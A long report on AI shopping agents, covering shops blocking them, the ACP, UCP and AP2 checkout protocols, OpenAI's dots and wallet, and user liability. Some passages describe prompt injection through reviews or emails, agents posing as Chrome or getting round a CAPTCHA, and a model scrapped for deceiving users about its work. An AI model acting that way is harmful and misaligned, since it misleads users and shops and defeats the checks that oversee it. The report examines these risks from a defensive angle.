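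A valid signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't show that the user approved the purchase or that the agent will behave well. A request without a signature might come from a person, a disguised bot or an honest agent whose maker hasn't adopted the standard. Signing also suits hosted agents better than local ones. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it puts the same key in a program on every user's computer, someone will extract it. OpenClaw's users could each create their own keys, but a shop would have no particular reason to trust those keys.

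### Why shops want to keep agents out

eBay explained its policy in general terms. In a statement to E-Commerce Times, it wrote that its rules "help keep interactions predictable and safe" and allow it to protect buyers and sellers and apply usage limits. Analysts in the same article suggested more specific reasons.

David Eberle, who runs the AI company Typewise, mentioned fraud, hijacked accounts and scalping (buying scarce goods to resell at a higher price), which are all real problems for a marketplace. But scalpers have good reason to disguise their bots, so a ban in eBay's terms mostly affects ordinary shoppers who follow the rules. A limit of two items per customer would restrain scalpers whether or not they used an agent.

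The analyst Rob Enderle worried that agents could make auctions look unfair and drive bidders away. eBay already bids automatically for buyers who set a maximum price, so its auctions evidently work with some automation. An agent that watched thousands of listings for bargains would automate much more of the buying process.

Enderle also expected more disputes over fixed-price goods, because agents make mistakes and users give vague instructions. That risk is the best argument for human review, since a buyer who checks the size and price before paying will catch many of those mistakes. But it does not explain why eBay's clause also covers agents that ask for the buyer's approval first.

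Server load is a weak reason to exclude an agent that shops for one person. eBay has published no figures on the load from personal agents, and a shop can cap requests without banning agents. Shopify's interface for agents, for example, limits requests from each network address.

An agent that skips sponsored listings threatens Amazon's advertising income, which was $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. eBay also sells advertising but relies mainly on transaction and listing fees. Bill Schneider of the software company CommerceIQ argued that eBay would lose commission if bots drove prices down.

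eBay would probably lose little commission if agents found buyers lower prices. Suppose it took 10%, and an agent bought shoes on eBay for €95 when the user would have paid €110 there. eBay would earn €9.50 instead of €11. If it blocked the agent and the user went to another shop, it would earn nothing. Counting only commission, blocking pays only if more than 86% of these users come back and buy the more expensive pair themselves. If each purchase made without an agent also brought in €3 of advertising revenue, the threshold would fall to about 68%. A shop with a large advertising business therefore has more reason to block agents.

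For now the ban costs eBay little because few people shop through agents. Katherine Black, a partner at the consultancy Kearney, said the ban gives eBay time to prepare and "potential leverage to negotiate on take rates and advertising". Her explanation fits eBay's conduct better than a general objection to automation does, since eBay exempted Google's bot, worked with OpenAI and launched its own shopping agent in May 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. The ban could become expensive if agents catch on. Analysts cited in E-Commerce Times expect them to handle $190 billion to $385 billion of US online sales by 2030.

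According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use but not read. Both statements could be true, which leaves open how safe that storage is. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history, though some users would count that as an advantage.

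Amazon's own conduct weakens its argument that agents should respect each shop's wishes. Its Buy For Me feature offers products from other companies' websites inside the Amazon app, and small businesses complained that Amazon had used their product data without consent, according to Morton.

### When a shop refuses an honest agent

Suppose the shoe buyer's agent follows Amazon's rules and sends "Agent/ShoeFinder" with its first request. Amazon's server finds that name on a list of unwanted agents and returns a warning instead of the page. Amazon doesn't have to give the agent or the user a reason, and its terms forbid the agent to return once Amazon has asked it to stay away.

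| Next step | Result | Position under Amazon's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The user shops by hand | Gets the shoes, without the agent's help | Allowed |
| The agent tries another shop | May find the shoes there | Allowed |
| The maker asks Amazon for access | Has to wait, with no right to a yes | Allowed |
| The agent sends Chrome's string | May get the shoes if Amazon doesn't notice | A breach that puts the user's account at risk |
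| The user solves a CAPTCHA and hands control back | May get the shoes | Probably a breach, because the agent gets round a block |

The agent that identified itself failed to buy the shoes, and if the user was logged in, it also showed Amazon which customer uses an agent. An agent that had posed as Chrome from the start might have bought them unnoticed. Amazon could make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves by promising to admit those that meet published standards, but its terms contain no such promise.

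Amazon would have blocked Muse even if it had identified itself, because Amazon wanted its store kept out of the assistant entirely. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, even though OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

The agent would need eBay's permission before its first request, whatever name it gave itself, whereas on a Shopify store it could fill the basket and, once the user approved, complete the order. A shopper could in theory ask eBay for permission, but the agent's maker would be much more likely to get it, usually by adopting one of the checkout protocols that shops and AI companies have agreed on.

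## Checkout protocols for approved agents

Checkout protocols give approved agents a standard way to order through a shop's software interface instead of its web pages. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. Also in September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers consent and payment. In January 2026 it added the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of the order.

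### An order through OpenAI and Stripe's protocol

Suppose ChatGPT has found the shoe buyer a pair for €109 at a shop that supports ACP. The order then goes as follows:

1. ChatGPT asks the shop to open a checkout session and sends the product number, the quantity and the delivery address.
2. The shop returns the basket and the delivery options, €6 for standard and €12 for express.
3. ChatGPT chooses standard delivery, and the shop returns a new total of €115.
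4. The user approves the order and picks a saved card. OpenAI sends the card details and a spending limit to the shop's payment processor, which returns a payment token, a single-use code that stands in for the card.
5. ChatGPT sends the payment token to the shop, which charges it, creates the order and returns a link to it.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the shop sends the full, authoritative basket with every reply, so the agent never has to read a total off a screenshot. The shop is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and takes the payment. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* makes clear that OpenAI does not take on that role.

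The payment token protects the card, because a thief could use the token only once and only up to the limit. But it does not carry the user's signature, so if the user later denies approving the shoes, the shop has to rely mainly on OpenAI's records of the chat.

### The same order through Google's protocols

UCP works in a similar way but starts with an exchange of profiles. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specification, each side publishes a file that lists what it can do and the public keys that verify its signatures. With AP2 switched on, the order takes these steps:

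1. The agent reads the shop's profile, which is at a standard address on the shop's site.
2. The agent asks for a checkout and includes the address of its own profile. The shop reads that profile and works out which functions both sides support.
3. The shop returns the basket, with its total of €115, and signs it.
4. The agent checks the signature and drafts two approvals, called mandates. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example.
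5. The agent sends one mandate to the user's wallet company, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the payment token and the other mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user's bank wants an extra check, the shop pauses the order and sends a link for the user to open. Without AP2, the user has to finish every UCP order by hand, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*. Once both sides agree to use AP2, neither may go back to an unsigned checkout in that session.

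### Who signs what

| Document | Who signs it | What it covers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | The shop | Items, prices and total | The agent |
| Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider | Approval of that basket | The shop |
| Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent's provider | Amount, payee and card | The wallet company, the card network and the shop's processor |
| Receipts | The shop and its processor | Whether they accepted the order and payment | Anyone who later settles a dispute |

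Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the basket's contents. If anyone changes the price or the size, the code no longer matches, so a thief can't attach the user's approval to a different order.

The second column of the table offers two choices because AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user's wallet signs with a digital credential from a bank or card network. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents. According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop then trusts that the provider's signature "implies user consent", so the proof of consent is only as reliable as the provider.

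The mandates described so far are "closed": they approve one particular basket. A user who won't be present to approve the basket instead signs "open" mandates, which set limits and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself and presents both sets. Older accounts of AP2 use other names; PayPal, for instance, describes an Intent Mandate, which served much the same purpose as today's open mandates.

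### An agent that exceeds its limit

The Agent Payments Protocol documentation gives an example in which a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop. The agent finds them for $199 and buys them. The open mandates expire after an hour.

Now suppose the shoe buyer signs open mandates for one pair from one shop, for no more than €120, and leaves. The agent chooses express delivery by mistake, which brings the total to €121. It signs a closed Payment Mandate for €121 and sends it to the wallet company with the open one. The wallet company's software compares the two amounts, rejects the closed mandate, and returns a signed receipt that records the error. It releases no payment token, so the shop isn't paid. The agent can then switch to standard delivery and sign again for €115, or ask the user to approve the extra euro.

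The agent can't bypass this check, because AP2 requires ordinary code to do the comparison. Its designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every agent as a possible attacker. A malicious product review might convince the model that the user would pay €500, but the wallet company would still refuse the payment.

However, the limit applies to each payment separately, so a hijacked agent could try to spend €230 by buying two pairs in separate €115 orders. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but part of the agent's own harness has to enforce that rule. Wallet companies and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

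AP2 defines the payment limit in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of "100.50", which makes sense only in dollars. A wallet company that read 12,000 cents as €12,000 would enforce a limit a hundred times too high.

AP2's standard limits on a basket cover the permitted shops and a list of product numbers, so a user can't simply sign a mandate for "road running shoes in size 42". The agent has to find suitable shoes before the user leaves, and may buy only shoes on the list. Developers can define new types of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognise one must refuse the order. Shops can also bring the user back if the request is too vague. For now, AP2 suits someone waiting for a price drop on a known product better than someone who wants the agent to choose.

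### How a dispute would work

If the buyer complains, whoever judges the dispute collects both mandates and both receipts, checks the signatures, recalculates the basket's hash and confirms that all four documents refer to the same order. According to the Agent Payments Protocol's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, these documents can then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records, so a card network would still decide the dispute under its own rules.

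| Complaint | What the documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never ordered these" | Whether a valid signature approved the basket | Whether someone else used the phone, or the provider signed without asking |
| "They sent the wrong size" | Which size the shop agreed to sell | What was in the parcel |
| "The agent bought the wrong model" | Whether that model was on the user's list | Whether the user understood the list |
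| "There was a cheaper pair" | Whether the price was within the limit | Whether the agent looked for one |

The documents should be most useful against a shop that changes an order or a customer who falsely denies one. They are least useful when a user complains that the agent overpaid. An agent can stay within a €120 limit and still buy a €115 pair that another shop sells for €95. The user will have signed away the right to object to the shop about the price, and AP2 creates no claim against the agent's maker.

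If the agent's provider signed the mandates, it would supply the main evidence in disputes where it might be at fault. A credential issued by the user's bank avoids that conflict of interest.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first product based on ACP, on 29 September 2025. It let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers using Instant Checkout completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart had ended the pilot by 24 March 2026.

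The figures don't show that people dislike buying through agents, because those who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy, and Instant Checkout at first handled only one item per order, which is impractical for groceries. But other data also suggest that shoppers like to find products in a chat and pay elsewhere. Adobe Analytics reported that in the first quarter of 2026, visitors who came to US retail sites from AI services were about 42% more likely to buy than other visitors.

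Walmart still offers its products in ChatGPT but now handles checkout itself. Its shopping assistant, Sparky, works inside ChatGPT, and Walmart also plans to bring it to Google's Gemini. Shoppers log in to their Walmart accounts and pay in Walmart's system. Walmart therefore controls the assistant and the payment page, while OpenAI gives it access to ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI later discontinued its checkout initiative too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported on 11 November that the company was concentrating on helping people find products and businesses. It continued to work on payments, though. Visa had announced in June that it was building its payment network into ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). In November, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT wallet, which 24matins'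 *Le shopping par intelligence artificielle devient une réalité chez OpenAI* (2026) describes as limited to some US Pro subscribers.

ACP itself outlived Instant Checkout. Stripe still documents it, and the payments company Adyen runs a version for its merchants.

### Which sellers joined

More retailers support UCP. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, according to a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which also lists Best Buy, The Home Depot, Macy's, Flipkart and Zalando as supporters. Supporting a standard is easy, so the list is weak evidence of how many orders go through it. Google uses UCP for purchases inside Gemini and AI Mode, its conversational search.

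AP2 is at an earlier stage. Its sample agents use mock payment services, and users are expected to delegate whole purchases "in the near future", according to its FAQ. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, whose working groups will develop it further.

Amazon was not among UCP's founders and has begun blocking rival companies' agents, so a user whose agent depends on these protocols may be unable to shop through it at the largest online retailer in the US. eBay decides case by case which agents to admit.

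The largest reported volumes come from China, where Alipay announced more than 120 million AI payments in one week of 2026. One of Alipay's main partners is its affiliate Alibaba's assistant, Qwen, which can order food and drinks through Alibaba's own delivery service. Agreeing on a protocol is much easier when related companies run the agent, the shop and the payment service.

### The card networks' schemes

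Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme for payments by agents in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a payment token tied to a particular agent, so the user can cancel one agent's access and keep the card. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can pay this way. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which approved agents sign their requests to shops.

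These schemes give the card networks some control over agents at every shop that takes their cards. An unregistered agent can still type an ordinary card number into a payment page, but a bank may mistake the order for fraud. Through AP2, the bank can also learn that an agent is paying and, as PayPal explains, whether the user was present. A bank could use that information to stop a hijacked agent, or to decline payments from agents it has no agreement with.

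### Can a small or self-hosted agent take part?

On paper, UCP lets any agent with a public profile approach any shop without registering first, which its specification calls "permissionless onboarding". An OpenClaw user could meet the technical requirements by creating a signing key and putting a small file on a website with a secure, stable address.

But the specification leaves shops "full control over their access policies". It advises them to keep a list of pre-approved agents, which get faster service, and to limit the resources they spend on unknown ones. A shop may tell an unknown agent to retry later while the shop checks its profile. This is a sensible defence against floods of fake agents, but it means a home-built agent may have to wait for an answer that ChatGPT gets immediately.

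The companies that run these interfaces for shops add their own conditions. Shopify accepts either an access code or signed requests. Adyen requires an Adyen API key with a particular permission, as well as signatures for checkout sessions. According to Salesforce's *Configuration and Discovery*, anyone can read a shop's profile, but the steps for connecting an agent differ by AI company, and Google has its own setup. For ACP, AI companies must contact Checkout.com before they can use Checkout.com's payment tokens, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. A start-up could probably complete each of these processes, but someone running an agent at home is unlikely to do so for hundreds of shops.

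Payment is the other obstacle. If agent providers sign the mandates, every shop has to decide which providers it trusts, and it has no reason to trust an individual OpenClaw user. A bank-issued credential would solve this, because the shop has to trust only the bank and the same credential can authorise many agents. The user would need a bank that issues such credentials and a shop that accepts them.

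An agent that fails these tests may still help the user place an order. When the agent and the shop can't agree on how to proceed, UCP advises the shop to return a link to the basket, the product or its home page, where the user can finish the order by hand.

### What the user gets to see

The shop controls which products, prices and payment methods its interface offers. The shop's signature proves, for example, that it offered a pair of shoes for €109, but not that it offered everyone else the same price. A user who suspects a worse deal would have to compare the offer with the shop's ordinary website.

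Under AP2's documentation, the agent should also pass on the shop's loyalty offers and "cross-sell and up-sell information". Some users buying shoes will want to hear about matching socks, but an agent advocate should be free to leave such offers out when the user has asked only for shoes. A shop could, however, make passing them on a condition of access.

The agent's maker, rather than either protocol, ranks the products. It does so before the first checkout message and may have a financial interest in the result. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that sellers would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee would not affect product results. Press reports in January 2026 put the fee at 4% for Shopify's merchants, or €4.60 on a €115 order. OpenAI also said that, when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether they offered Instant Checkout.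 Shops that paid the fee therefore had an advantage over shops that did not, even if the fee had no influence on the ranking.

That conflict ended with Instant Checkout, but advertising creates a similar one. Nichols (2026) reports in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* that Shopify's US merchants can now connect their stores to ChatGPT and advertise there. OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can't check this from their mandates, which record what the agent bought but not what it passed over.

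UCP can record some marketing data in an optional checkout field for campaign names and click codes. A shop can use these, like the tracking data in ordinary web links, to identify which agent or advert brought in the order. If the shop includes that field in the basket it signs, the user's records will contain it too. A harness could then show the user that an order came from an advert, though the protocol doesn't require it to.

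### Proof of consent and the approved list

Signed mandates answer one of the better objections to shopping agents, that a shop can't tell whether the customer approved the purchase. When Comet clicks "buy", Amazon sees a click from the customer's browser, with no way to tell whether the customer approved that basket. With AP2, the shop would receive a signed approval that it could check before shipping. eBay's demand for human review would also become enforceable, because the shop could insist on closed mandates that the user had signed personally.

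A local agent in a browser can try any shop the user can visit, but an agent that orders through a protocol needs approval from the shop, and often from its payment processor, a wallet company and a card network as well. Any of these companies can refuse the agent by leaving it off a list, and neither Google's specifications nor OpenAI and Stripe's give a rejected agent a right of appeal.

A shop can get proof of a customer's consent without a list of approved agents. Google designed AP2 to constrain agents that nobody has reason to trust, and a mandate signed with a bank's credential is equally good evidence whether the agent comes from OpenAI or runs on a home computer. A shop that turned away unapproved agents carrying such a mandate would need another reason, such as a maker's record of fraud or a wish to keep out a competitor.

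## OpenAI's dots: an agent run by the model company

Shops and payment companies are more likely to approve an agent from a large, well-known company. OpenAI presented such an agent, called a dot, at its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. OpenAI provides the dot's model, its harness and the computer it works on, and in November it added a wallet for the dot to pay with. The user can therefore hand a whole errand to OpenAI, but OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for the outcome.

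### What a dot does

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, add-ons that link ChatGPT to services such as email. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, adds that a dot learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams or text messages.

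Dots started on OpenAI's more expensive plans. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus worldwide and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

A dot also looks for work that nobody has given it. It reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools, a process OpenAI calls "proactive research" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once the tester approved. In OpenAI's shopping example, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

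In both examples the dot waits for approval before it contacts anyone. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots can complete some next steps by themselves and ask before sensitive actions. Read-only access limits the damage if a dot misreads something, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. A dot that reads an inbox unasked also reads strangers' emails, and a malicious one could influence what the dot later proposes.

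Early reviewers found dots useful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a short test by the journalist Casey Newton, who called his dot highly capable. The dot declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill out an insurance document by finding the lease and checking budget files.

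### Permissions and approvals

A new dot can use only its own virtual computer, according to *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees's hands-on account from the first week. It asks for access to other tools when a task needs them, and Voorhees found these requests well paced. Users can also let it work on one of their Macs at a time. A list shows the dot's recent activity.

ChatGPT has general rules for what connected apps may do. Before some actions, it shows a card that names the app and describes the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible answers:

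- deny the action
- allow it once
- allow it, along with future low-risk actions on the same account
- always allow supported actions, an option that only some personal accounts have

OpenAI says that actions such as making purchases, sending emails, deleting files and changing security settings may need extra review. The user can also set a default for each app, which partly determines how often a dot has to ask.

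OpenAI can stop an action too. It checks each request against the app's capabilities, the permissions the app's provider has granted, any workplace policies and its own safety protections. It may deny a request without showing the user a card, so a user whose dot can't complete a purchase may have trouble telling whether the shop, the app or OpenAI prevented it. OpenAI can also withdraw the whole account under the usage policies that apply to all its products.

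### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available to US subscribers on the Pro plan who have a US-issued card, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) sets out how a purchase works:

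1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what they authorised.
4. The card network provides a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the token, and the payment goes to the user's real card.

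Neither the shop nor the dot receives the real card number. Because the token looks like a card, shops can accept it with their existing systems, without adopting a checkout protocol with signed mandates. But they still have to let the agent use their sites. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) acknowledges that websites must avoid blocking agents by accident and that fraud systems must recognise their purchases. The wallet is useless at a shop that blocks OpenAI's agents on purpose, as Amazon reportedly plans to do.

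The check before each purchase protects the user well against a dot that spends money without permission, but less well against one that picks the wrong item, because the user has to notice the mistake on a small screen. The check may also be temporary, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

### What section 14 requires of the user

Section 14 of OpenAI's 13 November 2026 service terms covers "dots and agentic features" and gives the user three kinds of duty.

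The first is responsibility for the actions dots take and the content they share "on your behalf". The clause has no exception for actions the user never asked for or had forbidden. A user could argue that a forbidden purchase was not made on their behalf, but the next clauses make that argument harder.

The second duty is oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This includes clear instructions, suitable limits, and a review of the dot's actions and communications. The standard is flexible, and people will usually apply it after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to point to a check that the user could have made.

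The third duty concerns money. Users are responsible for transactions and must give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. The clause does not require OpenAI to correct those errors. Section 7 adds that people use connected apps at their own risk.

The table compares these duties with the user's controls, using the five elements of practical control.

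| Element | Duty under section 14 | Control the user has | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Give clear instructions, limits and purchase guidance | Written instructions; access granted tool by tool | The dot also finds its own tasks |
| See what it did | Review actions and communications; monitor accounts | Activity list; the wallet's purchase records | In October, users could not search their conversation with the dot |
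| Stop it | Provide oversight suited to the risk | Deny an action; disconnect an app | "Always allow" removes the prompt |
| Undo the result | Report errors promptly to the bank | The shop's returns policy; card disputes | Neither may cover a valid order for the wrong thing |
| Switch | None | Copy text out and connect another agent | The new agent has to start again with each app |

The duties fit the controls best when the user pays through the wallet, because the user sees every order before it goes through. They fit worst for background work, because a dot can work all night and a user who reviewed every step would save little time.

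There is also evidence that approval prompts are a poor form of oversight. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's trial of its coding tool with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic published these figures when it made automatic approval the default, so it had a reason to show that human review performs badly. A shopper may also look more carefully at a price than a programmer does at the fortieth command of the day. Even so, the gap between human and automated review is wide enough to cast doubt on a contract that relies on users to catch errors.

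A review also depends on an honest account of what the agent did. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned, but users are still safer checking their bank statement or the airline's confirmation email than relying on a dot's summary.

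### A flight on the wrong Friday

Suppose that on Wednesday 9 December 2026 a user in Chicago asks a dot for the cheapest direct flight to Denver "next Friday". The user means 18 December, but the dot chooses 11 December and finds a non-refundable ticket for $320. The wallet shows the order. The user looks at the price, approves the order with Face ID, and notices the wrong date that evening.

The airline can almost certainly hold the user to the ticket purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such a program can form a binding contract even if nobody knew what it was doing. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies if the program's action is legally attributable to the person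 it would bind. The airline's case is even stronger in this example because the user approved the order.

Section 10 of UETA lets a person cancel an order that resulted from their own mistake in using the seller's program, such as typing 11 pairs of shoes instead of 1, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The buyer must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable return instructions and not have benefited from the goods. Sellers can't remove this right through their terms.

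It probably does not help here. The dot chose the date, and the user gave the vague instruction to their own agent, not to the airline's program. Even if the approval counts as the user's mistake, airline websites normally show the date before payment, which gives the customer a chance to correct it. The dot may have been the only one to see that page, and a law written in 1999 does not settle whether that counts as giving the user a chance.

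Outside section 10, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract unless the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. The airline has no reason to know that a booking for 11 December is a mistake.

US airlines must also either let customers cancel without a penalty within 24 hours of booking or hold a fare for 24 hours before payment, but only for flights at least a week away. The mistaken flight leaves in two days, so the rule doesn't apply. The rule would have applied if the user had wanted 11 December and the dot had booked 18 December.

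The user could ask the card issuer to reverse the charge. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, credit card customers can dispute charges they did not authorise and services the seller did not deliver as agreed. But this user authorised the charge, and the airline is ready to fly them to Denver on the date on the ticket. OpenAI promises that the wallet keeps existing card protections "for eligible disputes", but this one probably isn't eligible. The record of the user's approval would also be good evidence for the airline. Unless the airline agrees to a change or a credit, the user loses $320.

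The result might have been different if the dot had paid another way. Section 14 of OpenAI's terms refers to "any account or payment method you provide", so the wallet may not be the only way a dot can pay.

| What happened | Prospects of a card dispute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved the wrong date in the wallet | Poor | The record of approval |
| The dot used a card saved in the user's airline account, without asking | Uncertain | The user had given the dot access to the account |
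| A malicious email made the dot buy a ticket for a stranger | Better | Proving that the dot acted for someone else |

In the second case a debit card may protect the user less than a credit card. Under US regulators' official commentary on debit payments, customers who give another person their card and permission to use it are liable if that person spends more than agreed, until they tell the bank to stop further payments. The regulators had relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is unclear whether the commentary extends to software. For credit cards, the law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a bank could argue that a user who connected the account had authorised the dot to buy.

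### Buyers in the UK and the EU

European users can often undo a purchase more easily. Buyers in the EU and the UK have 14 days to return most goods they order online, without giving a reason, so they can usually send back running shoes in the wrong size whether they or a dot ordered them. The right does not cover flights, or hotel rooms for particular dates. EU law also requires online sellers to let customers find and correct input errors before they order, a rule that resembles section 10 of UETA.

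The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, told businesses in 2026 that they are as responsible for their AI agents as for their staff. That guidance helps customers most when a seller's agent misleads them, and less when their own agent makes a mistake, such as in a dispute with an airline.

However, OpenAI is also a business that sells a service to the user. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and traders can't use contract terms to escape that duty to consumers. If a British user asked for "Friday 18 December" and the dot booked 11 December, the user would have a good argument against OpenAI despite section 14. If the user had asked for "next Friday", OpenAI could blame the instruction, though a careful human assistant would have asked which Friday the user meant.

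### What a user can take elsewhere

Users can stop using a dot, but they can take only part of what they have built up. Information they can read is the easiest to move. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that users can review, change or delete what ChatGPT remembers. They can copy clothing sizes, favourite airlines and household rules into another agent. ChatGPT has also long let users download their chats.

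The rest of the memory is harder to move. Suppose a user has corrected a dot fifty times about which emails are urgent. The new agent could read those corrections, but it might draw different conclusions from them. Under EU and UK data protection law, people can obtain the personal data they have provided in a format that another service can read. Regulators' guidance excludes from this right what a company has inferred from that data, and those inferences may be the most useful part of a dot's memory. OpenClaw's users have fewer problems moving their agent's memory because it is stored in files on their own computers.

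Connections do not transfer to a new agent. When a user links a calendar to a dot, the calendar company authorises OpenAI, so a new agent needs its own authorisation. Someone with twenty connected apps has to log in to each again, and some apps may not support the new agent. The user should also cancel the old authorisations.

Users can easily move instructions as text, but the instructions lose their links to files and apps. This can happen even to users who stay with OpenAI. The company plans to retire most custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, on 11 December 2026 and is helping their creators move to plugins, according to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI has also retired its Atlas browser, and its *ChatGPT* help index lists a guide to recovering saved browser data.

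OpenAI has also released the harness behind dots as open source, according to a Chinese account of the developer conference, so programmers can inspect it and build on it. The harness does not come with a user's memory, authorised connections or wallet. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers can also use their allowance in apps from about 15 partners. This policy is more generous than Anthropic's, which restricts Claude logins, and it lets users leave the dot without paying twice for a model. But they remain OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI chooses the partners.

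### One company for the whole errand

Convenience is an obvious reason to choose a dot. An OpenClaw user has to install the harness, pay for a model, protect the computer and fix whatever breaks, while a dot is ready within the ChatGPT app. OpenAI also employs security staff and can run automated checks on every action. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, such checks protect most people better than their own attention does. The wallet adds a protection that would be hard to match with a self-hosted agent, because the dot never has the real card number and so can't leak it.

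OpenAI also charges for dots through subscriptions. Meta plans to fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, which gives it an interest in how much people buy and where. Subscriptions give OpenAI less of a stake in users' purchases, but it is not neutral. It sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its service terms describe tools that let businesses manage their listings and set up their own agents there. A user's dot could therefore deal with a seller's agent that OpenAI also hosts.

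The main objection is that a single decision by OpenAI can affect every part of the service at once. When Anthropic changed its prices for OpenClaw users, they kept their agent and could connect it to another model. If OpenAI suspended someone's ChatGPT account, the user would lose the model, the agent, the cloud computer and the wallet, and would have to reconnect every app elsewhere. OpenAI can also change the price once people depend on their dots. In October, dots did not count against subscribers' usage limits, but Voorhees said this was only "for the time being".

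OpenAI is easier to identify than the several companies behind a self-built agent, but section 14 makes the user responsible for the dot's actions and sends complaints about purchases to the bank. This weakens the claim that dots give users one accountable company. OpenAI would be well placed to take on more of the risk because it runs the computer on which the dot works. If a user asked for 18 December and the dot booked 11 December, OpenAI could confirm the mistake and refund the ticket.

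## Experiments on whether agents buy and bargain well for their users

Users will eventually notice if an agent books a ticket for the wrong day, but they may never find out that it paid too much. Researchers look for such losses by repeating a purchase many times and randomly changing the details. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents usually followed clear instructions, such as a budget or a brand. When users left the choice open, agents often picked a product because of its position on the page or accepted the first offer.

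### A mock shop with shuffled products

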